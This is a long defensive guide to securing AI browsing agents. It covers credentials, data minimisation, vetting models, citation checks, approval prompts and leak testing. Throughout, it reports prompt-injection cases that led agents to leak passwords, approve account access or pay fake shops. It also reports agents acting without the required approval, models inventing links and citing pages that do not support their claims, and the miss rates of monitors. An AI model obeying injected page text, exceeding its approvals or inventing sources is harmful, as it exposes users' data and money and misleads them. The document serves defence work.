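A password manager stores each password with the site it is for and offers to fill it in only there. It won't offer the password to a site on a lookalike domain, however well that site copies the original. Passkeys go further and replace the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user's device or password manager, which uses it to sign a message from the site. The browser ties each login to the site's domain, so a fake site gets nothing it can use on the real one. Browsers also allow passkeys only on secure connections, which would have prevented the unencrypted logins in CredLeakBench.

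These protections depend on keeping credentials away from the model. If the user pastes a password into the chat, the agent can type it anywhere. According to Parker, the model in Chrome has no direct access to stored passwords, and the browser asks the user before signing in with Google Password Manager. The model can then request a login, but it can't copy the password into an email or a web address. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that a malicious script on the page can read the password after the browser fills it in, so the genuine site could still steal it if hacked.

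Domain-bound credentials would have stopped password theft in LoginTrap and on most of CredLeakBench's fake sites, if the agent had no other copy of the password. They would not have protected names, addresses or identity numbers, which people legitimately give to many sites. In Varonis's test, the passwords were in ordinary emails, where a password manager couldn't protect them. Domain-bound credentials also would not have prevented the approvals in Hossen's experiment, where the user was already logged in to the right service.

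### Sending only what the task needs

Agents should also limit what they give to honest sites. *AgentDAM* (2025) tests this by giving an agent private data along with a task on working copies of websites, then checking each action for leaks. Its standard is data minimisation, which means using potentially sensitive information only when the task requires it. AI safety institutes in Singapore and South Korea have also examined the problem. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support, with no attacker involved.

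Withholding private data from an agent is safer than telling the agent to keep it private. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* found that plain attacker-owned sites, with no hidden text or injected commands, could get private data even from agents explicitly told not to share it. An agent that compares train prices needs the route and date but not the passenger's passport number. The harness can release the passport number later, for one field on one site, if the booking requires it.

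Data minimisation would have greatly reduced the losses in LoginTrap and in Roy and colleagues' study, where the agents had the user's details from the start. In Varonis's test, it would have prevented an email from an outside address from triggering a search for passwords or customer records. Varonis similarly recommends giving agents less access to company data when a task comes from an unverified sender. Data minimisation offers little protection against a fake shop, though, because buying something requires a name, an address and a payment.

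### A second model that vets each action

Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which Parker describes, checks every action before the browser carries it out. The planning model reads web pages and proposes a click or some text to type. The critic receives information about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. It vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal and gives the planning model feedback so that the model can try another plan. If repeated attempts fail, the agent can return control to the user.

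The critic would probably have vetoed the approvals in Hossen's first scenario, since letting an outside company into an account has nothing to do with summarising a page. In the second scenario, the user had asked the agent to complete the setup, so the critic might have allowed it to register an address without detecting that the address belonged to an attacker. The critic might also have stopped some of the false logins in LoginTrap, but many genuine tasks require a login too. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic catches harmful actions or blocks useful ones.

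Such a critic would have difficulty flagging most of the payments in ScamWorld. A user who asks for a television wants the agent to buy one, so clicking the payment button serves the stated goal. The critic also can't see the fake reviews and strange terms that reveal the fraud. It might also have approved the false murder tip, because Claude had been asked to invent and perform tasks.

Iqbal's design, called INTACT, restricts an agent's actions based on where each part of a page came from. Its planning model processes one element at a time, such as a button or a comment, so text in an advertisement can't direct a click on the site's own payment button. In tests on 1,091 real pages with added attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past the planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. Those attacks could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. But INTACT relies on the site's owner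 being honest, so it would not have prevented the purchase from the fake Walmart store.

### Checking the terms of a payment

Wu and colleagues suggest checking the important terms of a transaction just before the final action. Before the agent starts browsing, the harness could record the terms the user agreed to, including the item, the highest total price, and whether the payment may recur. At the checkout, it would compare these terms with the site's and stop if they differed. Like Hossen's list of permitted actions, the record has to be specific. A $300 budget, for example, doesn't establish whether the user would agree to pay a $150 deposit to a private person.

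Such a check could have caught the hidden subscriptions, unexpected fees and private payees in ScamWorld, if the software could identify them on the page. It would do little about shops that charge the agreed price and never send the goods. Agents paid in 31% of the runs with this kind of fraud. Because the terms look normal in these cases, the agent has to decide based on what it can learn about the seller from outside the site, and on whether the payment method lets the user get the money back.

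## Choosing and checking the links an agent cites

Before paying an unfamiliar shop, an agent may look for reviews elsewhere and show its user a link to the review page it relied on. The user will probably trust that link more than a link in a stranger's email, because the agent chose it. If the link is bad, the agent's records may show nothing unusual.

A citation can fail because the address doesn't exist, the address belongs to someone other than the organisation the agent named, the page doesn't support the claim, or the page supports the claim but is wrong. Software can detect a missing page in a second, but a person may need an afternoon to establish that a real page is wrong.

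### Addresses that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links that 10 models had cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had once existed. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy, which gave rates of 3% to 13%.

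They call these rates lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in its deep research mode, in which an agent runs many searches and writes a long report. It cited 113 links per question, of which 13.3% were apparently invented, compared with 41 links and 3.5% for OpenAI's equivalent. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once worked, so it had probably found them through an outdated search index. But none of the dead links from four simpler OpenAI search models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think this fits models that write some addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results.

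Those 10 models are old, and invented links now seem rarer in everyday use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people donated. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links appeared to be invented, and about 95% or more came straight from search results. Some of the apparently invented links had also come from search results, which suggests that the archive test does miscount some real pages as invented.

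A developer can remove most dead links automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because the site blocked automated visitors, but most of those pages turned out to be real. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Having the harness delete dead links is therefore safer than asking the model to do it.

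Testing a link requires fetching it, so an address that the model composed should first pass the exact-address check. The harness can avoid this problem more simply by letting the agent cite only pages it has opened, which the harness can verify from its record of requests.

### Addresses that belong to someone else

A working link can do more harm than a dead one. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands, phrasing the question as an ordinary user might after losing a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the models produced 131 hostnames on 97 domains over several rounds:

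| Who had the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner with no active site on it | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Netcraft's 34% is a share of the different domains that models gave, not of their answers, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave a bank's correct domain nine times and a wrong one the tenth time, half of its domains would be wrong but only a tenth of its answers. Netcraft doesn't report the share of answers that were wrong. It found that models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global companies, probably because they have seen less text about the smaller institutions in training.

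A web search can still return a fraudulent link. When Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to an imitation on Google Sites, where anyone can publish a page for free. The page would have passed a domain reputation check because its registrable domain was google.com. Comparing the link with the bank's official domain would have exposed the imitation.

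When a model invents a domain that nobody owns, anyone can register it and receive the visitors the model sends there. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes the same problem in software, where models write programs that load components from invented domains, and whoever later registers such a domain can supply malicious components.

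*Phantom Squatting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, provides some evidence that criminals use domains that models invent. The team gave two small models from 2025 about 685,000 prompts about 913 brands. The models produced 2.1 million addresses, of which 13,229 were confirmed as malicious. About 250,000 invented domains were still unregistered. The team monitored the most attractive ones, and attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after Unit 42 identified them. One became the target of a ready-made phishing kit.

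These counts don't show how often ordinary users receive such links, because Unit 42 designed its prompts to make models invent links. The later registrations also don't prove that the attackers got the names from a model, because a phisher might think of the same plausible name for a bank's benefits portal. Either way, blocklists would probably miss a domain this new.

An agent should never supply a login or payment address from memory. It can use the address saved with the user's credentials, or one from an earlier bill or contract that the user knows to be genuine. If it has neither, it can tell the user which organisation to contact and leave out the link.

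### Pages that don't support the claim

A reader who clicks a citation and finds a real page about the right subject may assume that the claim is on it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested that assumption on research reports by 14 models. Their software paired each sentence with its link and opened the page. Another model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for seven of the models:

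| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of the seven but one of the lowest rates of support, so counting working links is a poor way to judge an agent's citations.

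More searching made the citations worse. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools twice, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. This share fell to 46% with a limit of 10 uses and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

However, the scoring was probably too harsh. The software applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier unlinked sentence in that passage, including any that the model had meant as its own comment. Longer reports may contain more such sentences, which could explain part of the decline. The judge of relevance was also given only 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of factual support had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down. The paper describes 130 questions, but the models' success rates are all multiples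 of 1/30, so each model may have answered only 30.

Amani and colleagues divided real answers into individual claims and looked for support in everything the agent had retrieved. The adjacent link supported 30% to 46% of claims, and other links in the same answer supported many of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the agent never cited. Many poorly cited claims are therefore true but have the wrong link or none, and an agent could fix them without further research.

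At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in anything retrieved, and these are more worrying. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent link supported. A model gave both scores, so the gap between them is more informative than the exact values.

Small models that run on the user's own device aren't ready for this work. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested one with 4 billion parameters, and about 42% of its cited claims lacked support even in the best setup.

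Journalists also found many sourcing problems in AI assistants' answers about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study that extended earlier work by the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the assistants in 14 languages. Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31% and a major factual error in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the others exceeded 24%, according to Particle.news' *AI Assistants Misstate Nearly Half of News Summaries, BBC/EBU Audit Finds*.

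Broadcasters have a stake in how assistants use their work, but the blind assessment at least kept them from favouring one assistant. The results were slightly better than the BBC's from eight months earlier. The EBU wanted to repeat the study regularly but doesn't seem to have published another round, so the figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

### Pages written for AI search

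An agent that quotes a page accurately can still mislead its user if the page is false, and some people publish false pages so that chatbots will repeat them. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, believes the network is meant to influence chatbots more than human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33.5% of the time, according to AIN.UA's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025).

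In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and counted answers that repeated a claim while warning that it was disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim. About 8% referred to a Pravda site, and nearly all of those came from Copilot.

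The references also appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that the mainstream press had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever exists. They see better coverage of neglected subjects as the remedy and think talk of Russian manipulation exaggerates the Kremlin's reach.

Alyukov and colleagues' criticism of NewsGuard's questions is fair, but their own test had only 13 questions, five of them NewsGuard's. The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will be the only source on many obscure topics, whether or not it planned to be, and they accept that someone can create a data void deliberately.

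*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a single page can influence AI answers in a data void, meaning a topic with little web coverage. The researchers published one page on each of 56 such topics and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly at most. The test assumes that something has already led the user to ask about the planted topic, so the risk for an ordinary question is far below 31%.

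Two other 2026 studies tested how newer models handle Russian claims. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the disinformation risk of websites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because mainstream outlets hadn't covered them. Both models repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that warned about the claim. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those cases and Mistral in 20%.

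The studies are easier to compare by how often a model endorsed a false or contested claim:

| Test | Topics | Answers that endorsed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda network claims, some widely debunked | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, Claude Sonnet 5 | Data voids only | About 20% |
| GDI, Mistral Large | Data voids only | About 34% |

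Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer than the chatbots in the first row, so its higher rate is probably due to harder questions. In August, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

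Some model developers now exclude propaganda sites from training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* does with the Pravda network. This doesn't protect an agent that finds the same sites through a search.

### What source ratings can add

A source rating could warn an agent about such sites before it cites them. NewsGuard's journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether it repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses its owner. *SWARM* (2026), a paper on Russian propaganda in search results, cites a comparison by Lin and colleagues (2023) that found different sets of ratings agreed closely. This agreement shows that a rating doesn't depend much on who gives it, but raters with similar training could share blind spots.

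American conservatives have accused NewsGuard of marking down right-wing sites. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to every site, that the criteria concern journalistic practice and not politics, and that some conservative sites outscore liberal ones. A difference in average scores can't settle the argument, because either biased raters or real differences in how the sites behave could produce it. Bias could affect some criteria more easily than others. Anyone can check whether a site names its owner, but whether it "repeatedly" publishes falsehoods depends partly on which articles a rater decides to examine. If an agent gives its specific reason for distrusting a site, and not just a score, the user can judge that reason.

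Ratings also cover only part of what agents read. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received. A single score for either site would be nearly meaningless because millions of people post there.

Even a good list of bad sites may not keep their claims out of an answer. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13. The sample is small, but the claims had probably spread to sites that weren't on the list.

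Reputable sites spread false claims too. A careful newspaper may accurately report a minister's false statement, or publish a figure and later correct it while copies of the first version stay online. A site's rating describes its usual practice and doesn't establish that a particular sentence is true. The rating is most useful for choosing which search results to open first and deciding how much confirmation a claim needs.

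### Checking one citation

Before it cites a page, an agent can work through five steps:

1. **Open the page.** A search result's title and snippet aren't enough, since the page may have changed or may never have contained the claim.
2. **Find the supporting passage.** The agent should be able to point to the exact sentences. If it can't, it should change the claim or find another page.
3. **Trace the primary source.** Many pages repeat a report, court ruling or announcement that the agent could read and cite directly.
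4. **Check the date.** The agent needs the date of the event as well as the date of the page, because a recent article may repeat an old figure.
5. **Compare an independent source.** This means one that learned of the fact in some other way, not another site that copied the same announcement.

In one test from its report, GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a claim that Russia had done so as of August 2026, with the Russian Ministry of Defence named as the source, to a statement that no evidence of this existed.

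The reports are real pages about the right village, so opening them reveals little wrong. Reading the supporting passages reveals more, because in the reports that Claude found, from the Russian state outlets Sputnik and TASS, the ministry *said* that its troops had taken the village. That supports the claim that the ministry announced the capture, which is weaker than what Mistral wrote.

Both outlets relied on the ministry, which is a party to the war, so their reports amount to one source. The announcement came on 19 July, so it can't show who held the village in August.

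Claude looked for independent confirmation from Ukrainian officials and two groups that monitor the fighting, the Institute for the Study of War and the open-source group DeepState, but found none. In one of its better attempts, Mistral noted that the institute's assessments did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements. Missing confirmation doesn't prove that a claim is false, but people who track the front line would normally notice the capture of a village.

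An accurate answer would be that the Russian Ministry of Defence announced the capture on 19 July and that no independent source has confirmed it, with a link to the announcement. Claude's answer was close to this. An exclusion list would have removed Sputnik and TASS from the search results, but the agent would still have needed the later steps if another site had repeated the announcement.

Running all five steps on every sentence would slow an agent down. The first two are quick enough to run on every citation, and a separate model can do the second. When Amani and colleagues used models to judge whether a page supported a claim, people agreed with 93% of the sampled judgments. The other three steps take more searching, so it makes sense to reserve them for claims the user is likely to act on, such as a drug dose, a filing deadline or a seller's record.

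## Asking the user and putting the checks in order

When the other checks don't settle whether a link is safe, an agent can ask its user. The user may know things that aren't in any list or model, such as whether they were expecting an email or already have an account with a shop. But people pay less attention the more often an agent asks, so asking works best when it is rare and comes after the other checks.

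### When current products ask

When ChatGPT can't verify an address, it may show a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". According to OpenAI, the dialog contains the address, a warning that the link could share data from the conversation with another site, and options to copy or open the link. OpenAI advises users not to open a link that looks odd and to ask ChatGPT for another source. ChatGPT can also build and run small programs in its Canvas and Apps features. OpenAI runs these in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and asks for the user's consent if it detects unexpected outgoing communication.

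Chrome's agent stops for a longer list of actions, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a help page:

| What the agent may do | Before which actions |
|---|---|
| Hand the task to the user | Completing a payment, accepting terms of service, creating an account |
| Ask for confirmation | Sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening sites with sensitive financial or health data |
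| Ask for permission | Signing in with Google Password Manager |

Some of these stops are more dependable than others. Parker says that Chrome recognises sensitive sites from a fixed list, but writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase. Presumably a model has to notice that a purchase is about to happen. Google warns that the agent might buy something without permission.

Google also has an agent called Gemini Spark, which asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. At that point it hasn't opened any pages, so the user can judge the task but not the sites.

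Other agents ask much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information up to the end of 2025 to document 30 agents. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet gave the user no way to step in once a task had started. Four of the 30 agents asked the user only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

The Index lists ChatGPT Agent among the products that require approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. But Michael and Roesner (2026) tested it in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way to approve or deny its actions in its remote browser. It opened Gmail there without asking. Both accounts could be right if the agent asks at checkout but not before reading email, or the product may have changed. They also saw Claude create an email draft without asking, even though they had set the tool for doing so to "Needs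 approval". A developer who builds on such a product should therefore test its approval steps rather than rely on the documentation.

### How people treat warnings

Security experts used to think that people ignore warnings, largely on the evidence of laboratory studies. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2006 study in which 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it. The paper then measures ordinary browsing, using data on 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox.

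People heeded browser warnings more often than the laboratory studies suggested. They clicked through 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. They clicked through 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas certificate warnings often appeared because an honest site was misconfigured. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered the user's decision by default. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

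An agent's approval requests have the same weakness as those certificate warnings, because they are frequent and usually harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do read some of what it shows them.

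A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

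The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so asking people about everything would have added almost nothing to the model's protection.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the automatic check. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Akhawe and Felt cite a study in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through warnings. Real users may therefore be more careful than the 13.6% figure suggests, though that wouldn't explain why the testers got worse during a session.

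### Approval by habit

People who approve many harmless requests can start approving requests automatically. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user answers 50 a day, they will see a dangerous one every 20 days on average, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing a system that asks five times a day with one that asks 500 times, but its results come from modelling, not from a study of people.

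In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in real work by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects went down, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

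The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits an explanation based on habit somewhat better than one based on better code.

Many people eventually turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of users' files. In 80 of them, the user let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. Among Claude Code users, 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

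Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, and on 22 October announced that most Claude apps would follow. The experiment covered only coding commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, which included browser tasks, no prompt injection succeeded against its newest models with the check on. With the check off, 0.09% succeeded, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

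### What makes a prompt answerable

A user can't judge a request from the next step alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. If the prompt shows only the approved recipient and the ordinary-looking file name, the user has no reason to refuse.

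The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every participant judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
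| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with so few participants, that improvement could be chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they knew their job was to review requests. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably miss more.

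A prompt for a web request should show the destination, the data to be sent and the reason for sending it. Instead of "Allow access to weather.example.com?", the agent could ask "Send *Leeds* and *12 December*, from your calendar, to weather.example.com? You asked: *Will I need a coat on my trip?*" A user can answer the longer question without knowing how addresses work.

When the harness asks the user to approve a request, it should take the destination and data it shows from the request itself, because the agent's own description could come from instructions on a hostile page. It can quote the user's original instruction as the reason for the request. If the request changes after the user approves it, the harness should ask again. If the harness can't turn part of an address into readable text, it should refuse the request, since the user couldn't judge it either.

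The prompt also has to interrupt the user. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% of those who saw a notice at the start sensed a risk, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder and 25% of those who received interactive alerts. The alerts seemed to help most when people could check the problem quickly. They raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Few people saw the alerts in each task, so these differences are uncertain.

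Alerts can also backfire. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

### One procedure for every request

The harness can combine all these checks in one order, and apply them to images and previews as well as pages:

1. List the private data that the agent can reach in this session, including its memory and any connected accounts.
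2. Look up where the address came from: the user, a search result, a fetched page or the model.
3. Apply the fixed rules about the exact address and the origin. For a login or payment, also compare the domain with the one saved for that account.
4. Look the address up in a blocklist, and collect facts such as the domain's age.
5. Have a separate model judge whether the request fits the user's task.
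6. Ask the user if the action is hard to undo, or if the harness couldn't verify the address and the agent can't find another route.
7. Record the request, the result of each check and the user's answer.

Any check can stop the request, and if the request is redirected, the new address goes through the same checks. The user can approve an address that the harness couldn't verify, but a prompt shouldn't let them approve opening a blocklisted link or sending a password to the wrong site. Anthropic's automatic check should likewise never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

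The order starts with the cheap checks that an attacker's text can influence least:

| Check | Cost | What an attacker can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and address provenance | Almost none, if the harness keeps records | Which links appear on a page, but not the record of where they came from |
| Fixed rules | A quick lookup | Which permitted site to misuse, but not the rule |
| Reputation | Sometimes a query to another company | How new the domain is and what scanners see |
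| Model judgment | A model call for each request | Much of the text the model reads |
| Confirmation | 16 to 39 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' study, and some of the user's patience | The page or email the user has seen, and any explanation the agent writes |

Privacy is another reason to check the exact address before looking up its reputation, since some lookup services receive the whole address, including any secret in it.

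Software can stop many bad actions before a person has to see them. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's rules. In tests with one small model, it cut harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor and 104 without it. *Building Browser Agents*, written by the founder of a company that runs a browser agent, argues for enforcing safety limits in code.

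Chrome's design has most of the same parts. It also scans every page for prompt injection while the main model is planning. Doing both at once saves time, and it works because the scan only has to finish before the agent acts on the page.

### How the procedure changes with the agent

An agent with no access to private data, such as memory, accounts or files, can skip most of the checks against leaks. It can open addresses it has composed itself, because they can reveal little beyond the user's question, though even that may be sensitive if it describes symptoms, for example. The agent still needs the reputation check and the checks on citations, and the harness should stop it from submitting forms. The agent should rarely need to ask the user anything.

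For an office assistant, the fixed rules matter most. It can read large amounts of private data but usually works with a few known services, so a short allowlist and an exact-address check block little legitimate work. The harness should turn off outside images and link previews, and ask the user before the assistant sends anything to a new recipient. It should apply the same rules to messages addressed to the user, because Copilot Cowork leaked files through such messages.

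A shopping agent needs to visit shops that aren't on any approved list, so its developer should let it read most sites and apply the strict checks at checkout. The agent doesn't need access to the user's inbox to compare products. In ScamWorld, telling agents to check for scams before paying sharply reduced harmful payments, so the developer should include this in the agent's standing instructions. The harness should also compare the seller and the terms with what the user agreed to, and ask the user before the first payment to any new seller.

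### Five requests

Suppose a personal assistant can read its user's email and calendar, and its harness follows the whole procedure. The examples are invented.

A user types `https://www.example.com/soup` and asks for the ingredients. The agent opens the page without asking for permission, because the model didn't write the address and so couldn't have hidden anything in it. The harness still checks the address against the blocklist and checks any redirects, since the user may have copied the address from a scam message. If the blocklist flags the address, the agent explains why it didn't open the page.

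Suppose a user asks about a rail strike, and the search tool returns a newspaper article published a few minutes ago. The agent opens it only to read it. The article may be too new for an index of public addresses, but this harness also accepts addresses from its search tool. The search query has already left the system, so the harness should have checked the query for private data too.

**A model-written address with a query string.** The calendar shows a trip to Leeds, and the agent writes `https://weather.example.com/forecast?town=leeds&date=2026-12-12`. The harness doesn't open this harmless address automatically, because the model wrote it after reading private data and the fixed rule can't distinguish a town from a secret. The agent searches for the site's public page about Leeds and opens that instead. If there isn't one, the harness shows the user the question about Leeds and 12 December.

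A user gets an email that an electricity bill is ready, with a link to a login page. The agent asks the user for permission to sign in at the address saved with their password, rather than through the link, and looks for the bill there. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the email is genuine, because this works either way. If the user has no saved login, the agent tells them about the email but leaves out the link.

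Suppose a user wants a kettle for under $50. A shop whose domain is three weeks old has the cheapest one, at $38, and an established shop sells the same kettle for $46. The agent can read the new shop's pages, but the harness stops it before it enters the user's address or card details. The shop isn't on any blocklist, but the agent can't find any independent reviews of it. Saving $8 is worth risking $38 only if the chance of fraud is below about 17%, and stolen card details could cost much more. The agent therefore recommends the established shop. If the user prefers the new one, the harness shows the seller, the total, the domain's age and whether the payment will recur, and leaves the final step to the user. If the user doesn't answer, the agent buys nothing.

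### Testing the result

A developer can test for leaks by giving the agent an invented secret and recording every network request that follows. Reading the replies isn't enough, because most replies in the Silent Egress experiment looked harmless even when the secret had leaked. The recording has to include requests from the user's browser, the messaging app and the company's own servers. The developer can then use measures such as Leak@k to see how early the secret leaked.

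The developer should also run the same version of the agent on a set of ordinary tasks, to measure false alarms along with leaks. If an agent leaks nothing in *n* independent runs, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so a developer needs about 300 clean runs to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

Some test links should start on a permitted site and redirect to one that the rules forbid. The harness passes only if it stops before contacting the forbidden site.

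The tests must also cover every app and every feature that can fetch something. Rehberger noted on Embrace The Red that ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked OpenAI's early protection. A developer who had tested only the website would have missed the problem. In a December 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), Rehberger said Anthropic had to fix a similar leak in Claude's iPhone app.

A grid of apps and actions helps to find such gaps. If a company has five apps, and each can load images, build link previews, open pages and run scheduled tasks, there are 20 combinations to test. PromptArmor offers a page where developers can test whether a particular agent leaks data through link previews in a particular messaging app. Developers should repeat the tests after every new feature or model update.

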